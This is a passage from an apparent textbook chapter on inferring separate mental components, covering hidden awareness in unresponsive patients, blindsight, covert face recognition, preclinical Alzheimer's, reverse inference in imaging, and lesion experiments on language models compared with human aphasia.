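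### Checks on a claim of dissociation

A researcher who claims that two tasks depend on separate components should be able to show the following.

- Each damaged system beats the other on one task, by a margin that holds up on retesting and does not come from scores stuck near the floor or the ceiling.
- More of the supposed shared capacity could not plausibly make either task worse. If it could, the researcher needs several levels of damage and a reversed association.
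- The gap between the scores is unusual given how strongly the two tasks correlate in comparable systems.
- The researcher has reported how many cases or lesions the search covered. A network makes this easy, because anyone can damage thousands of copies at random, with lesions of the same size, and count how often the pattern turns up.
- The best single-system rival has had its chance. Someone should build it at a realistic size, damage it in the same way and see whether it gives the same result.
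- Lesions at the same site have the same effect in other patients or other networks.

H.M. and K.F. do well on the first of these, and their lesions were in different parts of the brain. Two patients cannot show how common such cases are, or what a digit span of one does to learning in most people. But the old model of memory implied that K.F.'s pattern could not happen, and one well-tested patient is enough to refute that.

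## Patients whose brains and behaviour told different stories

H.M. and K.F. puzzled psychologists because each could do something that the other could not. In other patients, what the brain appears to be doing doesn't match what the person does. Some people lie motionless after an injury while their brains respond to spoken instructions. Others score normally on memory tests, but pathologists later find the deposits of Alzheimer's disease throughout their brains. Doctors can follow such people over time to check whether the brain evidence predicted anything, and whether examining behaviour more carefully would have predicted it too.

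### Imagining tennis

Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, studied a 23-year-old woman five months after a traffic accident. She was in a vegetative state, meaning that she had periods of wakefulness but showed no sign of awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home while an fMRI scanner measured blood flow in her brain, a rough guide to neural activity. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, each task increased blood flow in distinct regions, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

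Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger activity in movement areas automatically, without the patient deciding to imagine a game. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, until the patient heard the instruction to rest, whereas automatic responses to words fade quickly.

In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues gave similar tasks to 54 patients. Twenty-three were vegetative and 31 were minimally conscious, meaning that they showed slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Five of the 54 produced the expected patterns of brain activity. Nobody had managed to communicate with one man at the bedside, but in the scanner he used one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no", and correctly answered five of six simple questions about his life. The scan showed no clear answer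 to the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts, on average.

Further bedside testing found some sign of awareness in three of Monti's five patients, so the scanner was not the only way to discover that those three were more aware than their diagnosis implied. Routine examinations miss many such patients. In 2009, Caroline Schnakers and colleagues used a standard scale, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, to test 44 patients whose clinical teams had agreed that they were vegetative, and found signs of awareness in 18. Better behavioural testing would therefore correct many of the mistakes that make scans look impressive. But bedside testing found no sign of awareness in Monti's other two patients, and it could not get answers from the man who had answered questions in the scanner.

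### An EEG response and recovery a year later

Moving a patient from intensive care to a scanner is difficult, so later researchers used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For *Detection of brain activation in unresponsive patients with acute brain injury* (2019), Claassen, Doyle and colleagues studied 104 patients in one intensive care unit. None obeyed spoken commands, although some could follow an object with their eyes or move a hand towards a painful spot.

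Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* describes how a recorded voice repeatedly asked patients to open and close a hand, or to stop doing so. An algorithm then looked for a reliable difference in brain activity after the two commands, and found this difference in 16 patients, a median of four days after their injuries.

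| | EEG response | No EEG response |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed commands before leaving hospital | 8 of 16 (50%) | 23 of 88 (26%) |
| Could manage alone for eight hours a day after a year | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

The odds of this degree of independence were 4.6 times as high for patients with an EEG response (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 17.1), so the true advantage could be slight or very large. A missing response is much weaker evidence than a positive one, and would be a poor reason to give up on a patient, because 12 of the 19 patients who became independent had shown none.

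All 104 patients had failed the ordinary test of obeying a command, so the EEG distinguished between patients whom that test could not. But it detected responses more often after bleeding or a blow to the head than after a loss of oxygen, so it may partly repeat information already in a patient's notes. The study was too small to show how well the EEG predicts recovery among patients with the same cause of injury. To measure what the EEG adds, researchers would need to test whether it improves predictions based on age, cause of injury and the full bedside examination.

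Two small studies from 2025 used near-infrared light, which passes through the skull and shows changes in blood oxygen. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, the method detected a response to a tongue-movement task in 18 of 19 healthy people and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. Patients with a response had about three times the odds of obeying commands within a week, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 15.8. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* followed patients for six months. Three of the seven with a hidden response did well, compared with one of the 32 without. Both results are consistent with the EEG study, but neither study is large enough to show how far a doctor should rely on them.

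### One patient in four

The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), used fMRI, EEG or both to examine 353 adults from six centres in Europe and North America. Of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity, a combination called cognitive motor dissociation. It occurred in 39 of 108 patients with a traumatic injury and 4 of 45 who had had a cardiac arrest.

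The other 112 patients provide a check on the method, since they visibly obeyed commands and so certainly understood them. The brain tests detected a response in 43 of them (38%) and missed the rest. In the centres' earlier trials, each with 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, 70% to 100% responded.

| Brain tests used | Responded, of those with no visible response | Responded, of those with a visible response |
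|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

Bodien and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the difficulty of the tasks. Imagining tennis for several minutes takes more memory and persistence than squeezing a hand once. They also set strict statistical thresholds because they would rather miss a response than report one that was not there. If patients with hidden awareness fail the tests as often as visibly responsive patients do, the true share with hidden awareness is well above 25%.

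The figures can also be read less hopefully. Positive brain tests were only one and a half times as common among people who certainly understood commands as among people who seemed not to. This may be because many of the unresponsive patients also understood, or because some of the positive results were noise. If some were noise, testing people twice would make a false positive more likely.

fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance, which deepens this doubt. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two tests always agree, was 0.02 to 0.04. Missed responses alone would not push it so low. If half of the patients could follow commands, and each method independently detected 40% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, kappa would be about 0.18. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between sessions, or that the two methods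 measure different things. The share of unresponsive patients reported to have hidden responses also ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, though the centres used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patient.

### EEG recordings without a command

In November 2026, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues tested the noise explanation directly in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They took EEG recordings from patients who had received no experimental commands, marked imaginary commands at the times each published method would have used, and ran that method's analysis. Any "response" it detected had to be a false alarm.

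Of ten published analyses for detecting whether patients were following commands, seven flagged between 0% and 6.9% of the patients. The other three flagged 14%, 22% and 23%, and did about as badly on 730 new patients. They also flagged 12% to 27% of people in a coma a day after cardiac arrest. Repeating a test made the problem worse, with one analysis flagging 14% of patients after a single run but 63% when a positive result on any one of seven runs was enough.

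The worst of the three, a comparison of brain rhythms published in 2011, should by its own rule have flagged only 5%. It treated several measurements taken during one command as independent, although measurements taken close together tend to be alike, so it underestimated how much the signal varies by chance. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the analysis flagged 0.8% of new patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements rather than resting. It could seldom distinguish imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right, so a positive result shows that the patient is engaged in some task but not what they are imagining.

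Bodien and colleagues cite the 2011 analysis among the methods that their centres had tried on healthy people, so some of the 60 patients who tested positive in their study may be false positives. It is hard to say how many, because the centres used several methods, and Gorenshtein and colleagues replaced experts' manual cleaning of the recordings with automatic rules. Gorenshtein and colleagues' versions of the other two faulty analyses also gave considerably different results from second versions written from the same publications.

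The 2019 method of Claassen and colleagues performed better, flagging 6.9% of the first group and 3.4% of the second. At those rates, about four to seven of 104 patients would show a false response, compared with the 16 responses that Claassen and colleagues found. False alarms would also make the link with recovery look weaker than it is. If five of the 16 responses were false, and those five patients became independent no more often than patients without a response, then about 57% of the other 11 must have become independent.

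### Watching the face more closely

A team at Stony Brook University tried to improve the behavioural test instead (Cheng, Swarna and colleagues, 2025, *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*). They filmed 37 comatose patients while playing them recorded requests to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongues. Their software, SeeMe, tracked individual pores on the face and could detect movements of about a fifth of a millimetre.

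SeeMe detected responses to "open your eyes" in 30 of the 36 patients with usable video, while doctors saw eye-opening in 25. On average, SeeMe detected eye-opening 4.1 days earlier than doctors did. In five patients, SeeMe detected responses but doctors never saw any during the study, and three of the five regained consciousness before they left hospital. Patients with larger and more frequent movements also tended to have better outcomes at discharge.

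These movements might have been twitches that happened to follow a voice. To check, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to identify from the movement which of the three commands the patient had heard. It was right 81% of the time for the eyes, 47% for smiling and 37% for the tongue, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. The evidence that patients understood the command is therefore reasonably good for eye-opening and poor for the tongue. They also haven't established how often SeeMe reports a response when there isn't one, and such false positives were the problem with the EEG analyses.

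A camera costs far less than a scanner, and SeeMe may find many of the same patients as EEG does, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare the two on the same people. Until someone does, the 25% in Bodien's study is best read as what brain tests add to a bedside examination. They could add much less to the best available behavioural test.

Brain evidence has its clearest advantage with patients who cannot move at all. In October 2026 Claassen's group reported that unresponsive patients in intensive care had learned to raise and lower the pitch of a tone using brain activity recorded by EEG electrodes. Claassen called the device "only a first step" towards communication (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice*, 2026). If patients can control the tone well enough to answer questions, doctors will have a new behaviour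 to test, because they will be able to check the answers as Monti's team did.

### Blindsight

Some patients respond normally but deny having an ability that tests show they have. The best known is D.B., who had part of his right visual cortex removed to treat a malformation of the blood vessels. Afterwards he said that he saw nothing across much of the left half of his visual field. Lawrence Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues tested him in that area in 1974. D.B. insisted that he was guessing, but he could point to a light, and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones and an X from an O, far more accurately than he would have by chance. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight.

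The evidence for blindsight was behavioural, and came from making D.B. choose between options instead of asking him what he saw. Brain research helped suggest this test. Monkeys without a visual cortex could still respond to things they saw, while people with similar injuries said they were blind, but experimenters had made the monkeys choose and had asked the people to describe what they saw. As with the source tag on Lapuschkin's horse pictures, researchers used a fact about the system's insides to see where an ordinary test would be worth running.

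John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith argued in 1983 that blindsight might be weak but otherwise normal vision in someone reluctant to say "I see it". Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people judge faint signals, shows how this could happen. Suppose that a blank screen produces an internal signal that averages 0, that a faint light produces one that averages 1.5, and that both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious person who reports a light only when the signal exceeds 3 will report just 7% of the lights. But if a light appears in one of two intervals, and the person picks the interval with the stronger signal, they will be right

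Φ(1.5 / √2) = 86%

of the time, where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. This person would look very like D.B. without having any unconscious vision.

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this explanation in 1997 on another patient, G.Y. A researcher can use a person's answers to either kind of question to calculate how well the signal separates lights from blanks, however cautious the person is. For healthy people looking at very faint targets, both kinds of question gave about the same result. For G.Y., the forced choices gave a clearly higher result, and caution alone would not produce that gap.

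The dispute has continued because some patients with blindsight report a vague feeling that something moved, rather than no experience at all. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that such patients have conscious but degraded and unfamiliar vision, which they hesitate to call seeing. To explain G.Y., Phillips has to appeal to more than a weak version of ordinary sight, but not to unconscious perception.

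Researchers have learned more from brain experiments about the route visual information takes than about awareness of it. In 2010 Michael Schmid and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost part of their visual cortex but could still detect targets in the affected area. When they temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, the monkeys could no longer detect the targets. D.B.'s guesses could not have shown which pathway carried the information. But the result is compatible with both accounts of what he experienced, because a degraded conscious image would also need a pathway to the rest of the brain.

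### Faces that patients cannot recognise

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, cannot recognise familiar people by their faces. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed one such patient, L.F., a series of familiar faces and read out five names with each. L.F. could not pick the right name. But his skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, was highest for the right name about 60% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A year later Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio found that two more patients had stronger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones.

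An electrode on the hand picks up a signal that the patient does not control and an observer would not notice. Response times also turned out to reveal recognition that a patient could not report. Edward de Haan, Andrew Young and Freda Newcombe tested P.H., who could not recognise faces after a motorcycle accident. They asked him to decide whether printed names belonged to politicians and to ignore the face beside each name. He was slower when the face and name came from different categories. P.H. also learned to pair faces with their true names more easily than with false ones.

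One explanation is that these patients recognise faces normally but that the result no longer reaches awareness. In *Dissociated Overt and Covert Recognition as an Emergent Property of a Lesioned Neural Network* (1993), Martha Farah, Randall O'Reilly and Shaun Vecera showed that a simpler explanation could work, in which face recognition itself is damaged but not destroyed. They trained a network with no component for awareness to link faces, names and facts about people, such as their occupations. When they removed some of the units that processed faces, the network could no longer name most faces. Like the patients, though, it relearned true pairs of faces and names faster than it learned false ones, and faces still affected how fast it classified names.

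Both effects follow from how such a network stores information. Every connection contributes a little to every face, so the surviving connections still fit the true pairs better than any false ones, and a little training is enough to restore the true pairs. After damage, a face also produces a weak, distorted pattern in later parts of the network. That pattern may be too poor to select one name out of many, yet still influence a choice between "politician" and "actor". Recognising a face openly would then be a harder test of the same damaged system.

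Young and Mike Burton objected in 1999 that the damaged network still chose the right name from a short list more often than chance, while patients like P.H. did not. They preferred a model in which face recognition survives but its connection to knowledge about the person is weak. Tranel and colleagues reported in 1995 that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes recognised familiar faces but had no skin response to them. Face-blind patients show the opposite pattern, and this double dissociation means that a single capacity cannot account for both naming and sweating. It does little to weaken Farah's model, though, because damage to the route from the brain to the skin could abolish the sweating response however well the person recognises the face.

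Here the physiological recordings added little to what researchers learned from timing the patients' answers. A working model that researchers could damage on purpose moved the argument forward, because it showed that hidden knowledge does not require a separate, intact recogniser.

### Alzheimer's changes in people with normal scores

In the late 1980s Robert Katzman and colleagues compared the brains of 137 nursing-home residents with their earlier test results. Ten residents had been among the best performers in the home despite having many amyloid plaques, a mark of Alzheimer's disease. They also had heavier brains and more large neurons than usual, which might have given them a reserve to draw on. In 2006 David Bennett and colleagues found that such people were common. Of 134 older people who had died without cognitive impairment, 37% met the pathologists' criteria for at least an intermediate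 likelihood of Alzheimer's disease.

Even among people with no symptoms, those who met the criteria had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on tests of memory for events than those who did not. Nobody could notice a difference that small in one person, but it can be detected across a group. This suggests that people are classed as having "no symptoms" partly because the tests are not sensitive enough to detect mild ones.

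PET scans can show amyloid and a second protein, tau, in living people, so researchers could test whether these proteins predict later decline, which autopsies cannot do. In *Amyloid and Tau PET-Positive Cognitively Unimpaired Individuals Are at High Risk for Future Cognitive Decline*, Rik Ossenkoppele and colleagues (2022) followed 1,325 people with normal cognition. People with amyloid alone developed mild cognitive impairment at 2.4 times the rate of people with neither protein. The rate was about 15 times as high for people who also had tau in the medial temporal lobe, and about 19 times as high for those whose tau had spread further across the cortex.

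Brain pathology without symptoms predicts decline, but how strongly depends on which pathology the scan finds and how long the person is likely to live. Ron Brookmeyer and Nada Abdalla estimated in 2018 that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid and no other sign of the disease has a 29% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in her lifetime. For a 90-year-old woman, the chance is 8%, because she will probably die of something else first.

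A harder behavioural test may detect some of what the scans do. In 2020 Yen Ying Lim and colleagues had 80 older adults with normal test scores learn the meanings of Chinese characters over six days. Those with amyloid learned far more slowly, by more than two standard deviations, a gap so large for a study of this size that the result needs to be replicated. Ordinary memory tests take a few minutes and may involve too little learning to reveal a mild problem. If the result holds up, PET scans should be compared with learning tests that run over several days, and some of the scans' advantage may disappear.

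### Neurons that follow a blink they do not control

In all these cases researchers treated activity or damage in the brain as a sign of something real, but recordings can also mislead. In one well-studied example, rabbits learn to blink at a tone that starts just before a puff of air hits the eye and continues until the puff arrives. Theodore Berger, Richard Thompson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus during this training in the 1970s. Neurons there began to fire more within a few trials, before the rabbits had learned to blink at the tone. Later the neurons' firing rose and fell with the shape of the blink, starting slightly before it. This pattern did not develop when the tone and puff came at unrelated times.

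Leonard Schmaltz and John Theios had already removed the hippocampus from rabbits in 1972 and found that the animals learned the task normally. Without that result, someone might have concluded from these recordings that the hippocampus stores the learned blink. In 1984 David McCormick and Thompson traced the essential site to a small region deep in the cerebellum. Damage there abolished the learned blink, but the rabbit could still blink at the puff itself.

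Yet Stephen Berry and Thompson found in 1978 that two minutes of hippocampal EEG, recorded before training began, predicted how quickly a rabbit would learn. So a signal can improve a forecast of behaviour even though it comes from a structure the behaviour does not require. It may reflect something else that affects learning, such as how alert the animal is.

Removing the hippocampus shows that rabbits can learn the task without it, but not that it has no influence on learning. Paul Solomon and colleagues gave rabbits scopolamine, a drug that disrupts activity in the hippocampus and elsewhere. Rabbits with an intact hippocampus then learned slowly, but rabbits without one learned almost normally, so a malfunctioning hippocampus impaired learning more than a missing one. The hippocampus also becomes necessary if the task changes slightly. When half a second of silence separates the tone from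 the puff, rabbits without a hippocampus have great trouble learning to blink in time. The conclusion that blink conditioning does not need the hippocampus holds only for the version of the task in which the tone and puff overlap.

### From an active region to a mental process

Brain imaging studies of healthy people often run into the problem that Berger's recordings illustrate. Researchers see activity in a region that earlier studies linked to, say, fear, and conclude that their subjects were afraid. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference and used Bayes' theorem to show what it requires:

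P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

Most imaging studies estimate only P(activity | process), the chance that a brain region becomes active when people engage in a mental process. Inferring the process from the activity depends just as much on how often the region is active when people are not engaged in that process.

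Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, indicates language processing. In a database of imaging results, 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) found activity there, as did 199 of 2,353 comparisons that did not involve language (8.5%). If the probability of language processing starts at 50%, activity in Broca's area raises it only to 69%, because many other tasks activate the region too. The 69% is rough, since the database also reflects what researchers have chosen to study and how they have labelled their tasks.

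Tests of unresponsive patients rely on the same kind of inference, and false alarms matter just as much. Suppose that one unresponsive patient in five can follow commands and that an EEG test detects 40% of them. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, a patient who tests positive has a 67% chance of being able to follow commands. If the rate is 23%, as Gorenshtein and colleagues measured for the worst analysis, the chance is 30%. Owen's tennis test is stronger than most reverse inferences because the brain activity had to start and stop with the instructions and appear in different places for different tasks, which rarely happens by chance.

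### What a difference in activity can show

*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) describes a way to compare two theories using brain scans without knowing what each brain region is for. According to one theory, two experimental conditions differ in whether they involve some mental process, while according to the other, they involve the same processes to different degrees. Qualitatively different patterns of activity in the two conditions count in favour of the first theory.

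Henson's example is a dispute about how people recognise words they studied earlier. Sometimes they remember the moment of seeing the word, and sometimes they only know that it is familiar. One theory is that both judgments come from a single kind of memory, which is stronger in the first case, and the other is that they come from two kinds. Behavioural experiments had not settled the matter, perhaps because several processes all have to end in a single button press. When Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers, a region at the back of the brain was more active for words the volunteers remembered seeing, and a region in the right frontal lobe was more active for words they only knew were familiar.

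Henson set demanding criteria for calling such a difference qualitative. First, a direct statistical test must show that the regions respond differently to the two conditions. If one region passes a statistical threshold and another fails it, the second may just be noisier. A single process might still excite one region and suppress the other, so both must also change in the same direction, relative to a baseline, in at least one of the conditions. Finally, blood flow may follow neural activity more closely in some regions than in others. To rule out that explanation, the responses should cross over fully, with each region responding more than the other to its own preferred condition. Together these criteria amount to the reversed association that Dunn and Kirsner had proposed for test scores.

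Henson acknowledges that the inference assumes the same process does not use different regions in different conditions within one experiment. This is a weaker assumption than that each region has only one function, but it can fail. Plaut's reading network, for example, used the same two sets of connections for every word, but to different degrees.

A forward inference also can favour a theory only over rivals that someone has thought of. Henson and colleagues wondered whether the frontal region responded to hesitation, because people who find a word familiar without remembering why may check their memories more carefully. They ran a second experiment in which volunteers said how confident they were that each word was old or new. If the frontal region tracked the strength of a memory, its activity should have risen or fallen steadily from confidently new to confidently old. Instead, it was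 highest for unsure answers, whether old or new. The brain data still showed two processes, but one of them could be a check that people make before answering, so a single kind of memory was possible again.

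## Lesion experiments on language models

Researchers can silence any part of a language model, run the same tests before and after, and then restore the part. Neurologists, by contrast, have to work with whatever damage strokes and accidents cause. Several groups have used this method to ask whether a model has a part devoted to language, and whether damaging a model produces anything like aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a brain injury.

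### How an ablation study works

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from brain scanning. To find a person's language areas, neuroscientists compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read made-up words. The same comparison can be made in a model by treating each number in each layer's output as one "unit". Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total.

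1. Choose units by a contrast. The researchers ran 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words through each model. For every unit they calculated t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240), where m₁ and m₂ are its average values on the sentences and the non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A high t means that the unit is reliably more active for sentences.
2. Silence the units with the highest t, up to 1% of the total, by setting them to zero.
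3. Silence an equal number of random units in a fresh copy of the model, to see how much harm any lesion of that size does. AlKhamissi and colleagues made three random draws per model.
4. Give every version several kinds of test, to see whether the harm is selective.

AlKhamissi and colleagues identified language units in 18 models and silenced them in ten. All ten did much worse on language tests after the top 1% of units were silenced. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after the language lesion, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after a random one. Silencing just the top 0.125% of units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

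Lesioning the "language network" has not yet shown a single dissociation, because nobody found a task that the lesion spared. Many people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, but a language model receives every problem as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand a question on any subject.

The result also depends on how closely the random lesion matches the chosen one. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter control, which silences as many random neurons in each layer as selected ones. Silencing 5,228 neurons linked to grammar (1.1% of the model's total) changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the random neurons. Lesion size matters too, because a large enough lesion does nearly as much harm when its units are chosen at random. In *Different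 types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), silencing the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units silenced, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%.

### Zeros and averages

Setting a unit to zero may push it far from any value it normally takes. For example, a unit's value might average 40 and always lie between 39 and 41. It carries almost no information about the input, but later layers have learned to work with a number near 40. Setting the unit to zero shifts it by about 40 and may severely damage the model's performance. Replacing it with its average shifts it by at most 1 and probably has no effect. The two methods can therefore disagree about whether the unit matters, because the model depends on the unit staying near 40 but makes little use of how it changes from one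 input to the next.

Replacing units' values with their averages can also mislead, because a normal run may never produce all those averages together. Activation patching largely avoids this problem by copying in the values the same units had on another real input.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that zeroing could explain the language-network result. A few units in these models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding those values can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues think a search for differences in activation would tend to select these units. Size alone wouldn't cause this, because multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 doesn't change its t-statistic. But if the top 1% happened to contain more of these units than the random draws did, zeroing would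 still exaggerate the importance of the language units. Repeating the lesions with average values instead of zeros, or drawing random units with equally large values, would show whether it does.

### Reasoning, social understanding and two languages

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for reasoning units and social units in ten models. To find reasoning units, they compared hard sums with easy ones. To find social units, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. If hard problems are simply more fragile, any lesion will affect them most, so lesions to the chosen units must be compared with lesions to random ones. Lesioning the reasoning units harmed performance on hard maths problems more than lesioning random units did in three models, and lesioning the social units did more harm than random lesions on questions about false beliefs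 in four.

A larger follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Silencing the most active 1% of units did not harm performance significantly more than silencing random ones, and on one maths test, silencing the least active units did the most harm. On all three social tests, the units chosen for maths did more damage than the units chosen for social understanding, so there was no double dissociation, which would require each set to do more damage on its own kind of task.

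The evidence is somewhat better for separate languages. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports the effects of silencing neurons selective for Chinese or for English in 17 models. The researchers added up how much more each lesion harmed its own language than the other one, and the total was positive in every model. But the total can be positive without a true crossover, in which each lesion harms its own language more. Suppose that the Chinese lesion lowers the Chinese score by 5 points and the English score by 2, and that the English lesion lowers each score by 1. The total is (5 − 2) + (1 − 1) = 3, although the Chinese lesion does more damage on both tests, as it would if the two languages shared a single capacity. Which language was easier to localise also depended on how the neurons were ranked. The researchers concluded only that most models have some structure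 specific to a language.

### Formal and functional skills

Formal language skills concern the form of language, such as knowing that "keys" takes a plural verb. Functional skills include working out who ended up with a bottle of water and recalling the capital of France. The brain's language network responds to formal processing, and damage to that network can leave much of a person's functional ability intact. Hanna and colleagues tested whether five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters have a similar division, using five formal and five functional tasks.

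They avoided zeros altogether. For a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", they wrote a corrupted twin, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for a different verb. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task while every other connection carries activations from the twin. To score a circuit they used

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

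and they added connections until it reached at least 0.85. Ordinary ablation finds parts that a task needs, but it can miss others that the task also needs. A circuit has to be enough to do most of the task. These circuits were small, averaging 0.7% of a model's connections for verb agreement and 3% for remembering the colours of objects.

To compare the circuits, Hanna and colleagues measured overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share as a fraction of all the connections in either. They also ran each circuit on the other tasks.

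| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps provide little evidence of a formal module, because formal circuits share hardly more connections with each other than with functional circuits. Running the circuits on other tasks does separate formal from functional ones. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every shared connection equally, whereas a circuit does well on another task only if it contains the connections that matter most for that task. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. Formal tasks therefore seem to share some mechanisms rather than rely on a single system that handles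 all of them.

Hanna and colleagues' circuits suggest one way that silencing 1% of a model's units could destroy its language altogether. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each word position separately. Every circuit they found, formal or functional, used all the feed-forward blocks. A lesion that disrupted these shared blocks would ruin every task, but a researcher who tested only language would call it a language lesion.

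### Do damaged models develop aphasia?

People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack grammatical words, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense, and understand others poorly. Three studies from 2026 compared damaged language models with people who have these conditions and came to different conclusions.

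Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, argue for the closest match between damaged language models and people with aphasia. They used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a version that splits each feed-forward block into 64 "experts" and uses eight of them at a time. To choose which units to disable, they trained copies of each model on the speech of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the units by how much they contributed to the learning. They then disabled up to 2% of the units, starting with the highest-ranked, and gave the damaged models a text version of a clinical test that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score out of 100.

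Scores fell as the lesions grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than Broca lesions. In OLMo, the two soon led to similar scores. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, and the intact models scored only 94 to 95, so very little damage was enough for a diagnosis. The overall score also measures the severity of aphasia but not its type. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to check the type, but only on the models they had trained on patients' speech. For the lesioned models, they give a few sample answers, such as a bare "Yes" to "How are you today?"

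Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, counted individual symptoms instead. They damaged one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters each. They then used another language model to mark symptoms in 112,426 outputs and in 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia.

Damage to feed-forward blocks made the text vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic. Damage to attention did more harm to fluency and word forms. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage, so severity alone doesn't explain the contrast. The contrast was small, at 3.7 percentage points for all the symptoms combined, but similar patterns appeared in all three model families and when Roll and colleagues replaced weights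 with averages instead of zeros.

The differences between models and people were much larger. The model figures below cover some undamaged models, and a sixth of the AphasiaBank responses come from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

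Some of the loops may have occurred because the models always chose the most likely next word. But the symptoms also came in different combinations from those in people. Among texts labelled by speech specialists, 50 of the 306 from people fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 from models. Roll and colleagues did find that some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but only when they searched for such matches.

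The third study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026), trained a classifier to tell healthy speech, several types of aphasia and machine gibberish apart. It then searched for attention heads whose loss would make a model sound aphasic when telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which covered seven older models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). With four newer models added, it succeeded in 54 of 66. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat responded that it knew Cinderella, but its whole story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

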